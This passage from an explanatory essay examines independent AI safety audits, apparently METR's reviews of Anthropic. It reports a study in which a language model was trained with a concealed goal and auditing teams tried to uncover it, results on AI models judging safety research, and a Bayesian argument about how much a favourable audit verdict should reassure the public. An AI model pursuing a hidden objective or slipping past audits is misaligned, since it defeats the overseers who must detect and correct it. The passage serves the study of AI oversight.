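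A test closer to AI safety had a more encouraging result. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed; it could converse with the model but had no access to its weights or training data. With only four teams, this is weak evidence that access was the reason, but it fits METR's experience. METR cautions that the model's odd behaviours were common and easy to trigger, so the result is little evidence of whether auditors would catch subtler misalignment.

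Experts often disagree when there is no clear answer, as the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies did. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton found a similar limit in *TASTE*, a test of judging which of two AI safety research proposals is better. They estimated that people would agree with the experts' labels on 77% of pairs. The best AI model agreed on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

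This is only indirect evidence about audits, because choosing a promising research project is different from finding a flaw in a safety case. The labels also reflect experts' opinions rather than which projects worked. Even so, the scores are a reason not to let an AI reviewer replace a human one, especially when the model is reviewing itself.

### False comfort

Critics worry that audits make people feel safer than they should. METR has been careful about this, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR has not intended to claim that it has audited anything or provides meaningful oversight. But readers can easily miss that distinction when a company mentions an independent review in a press release.

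How much comfort a favourable verdict should give depends on what the evaluator would have said about a dangerous model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is not low. An evaluator would agree that it is low 95% of the time if that were true, and 50% of the time if it were false. After the evaluator agrees, the chance that the risk is not low falls to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 5.5%.

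If the evaluator would wrongly agree 90% of the time instead of 50%, the chance falls only to 9.5%, and readers learn almost nothing from the review. Nobody knows which figure is closer for METR. Five favourable verdicts don't settle the question, because one would expect them both from a good evaluator of low-risk models and from an evaluator that always agrees.

The best reply is that people should read the findings as well as the verdict. In its reviews, METR identified a misleading survey, weak monitoring and an argument that depends on models staying limited. These findings are useful even to someone who distrusts METR's overall judgement. Without the reviews, the public would have only the company's account.

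That reply works for researchers and regulators who read the details, but less well for a farmhand who sees an approval sticker on a sprayer. For people like him, the company should commit in advance to what it will do if the evaluator disagrees, such as keeping the machine out of the field until the two resolve the problem. METR's reviews so far have not tested whether Anthropic would do anything similar, because METR has never told Anthropic that its risk was too high.
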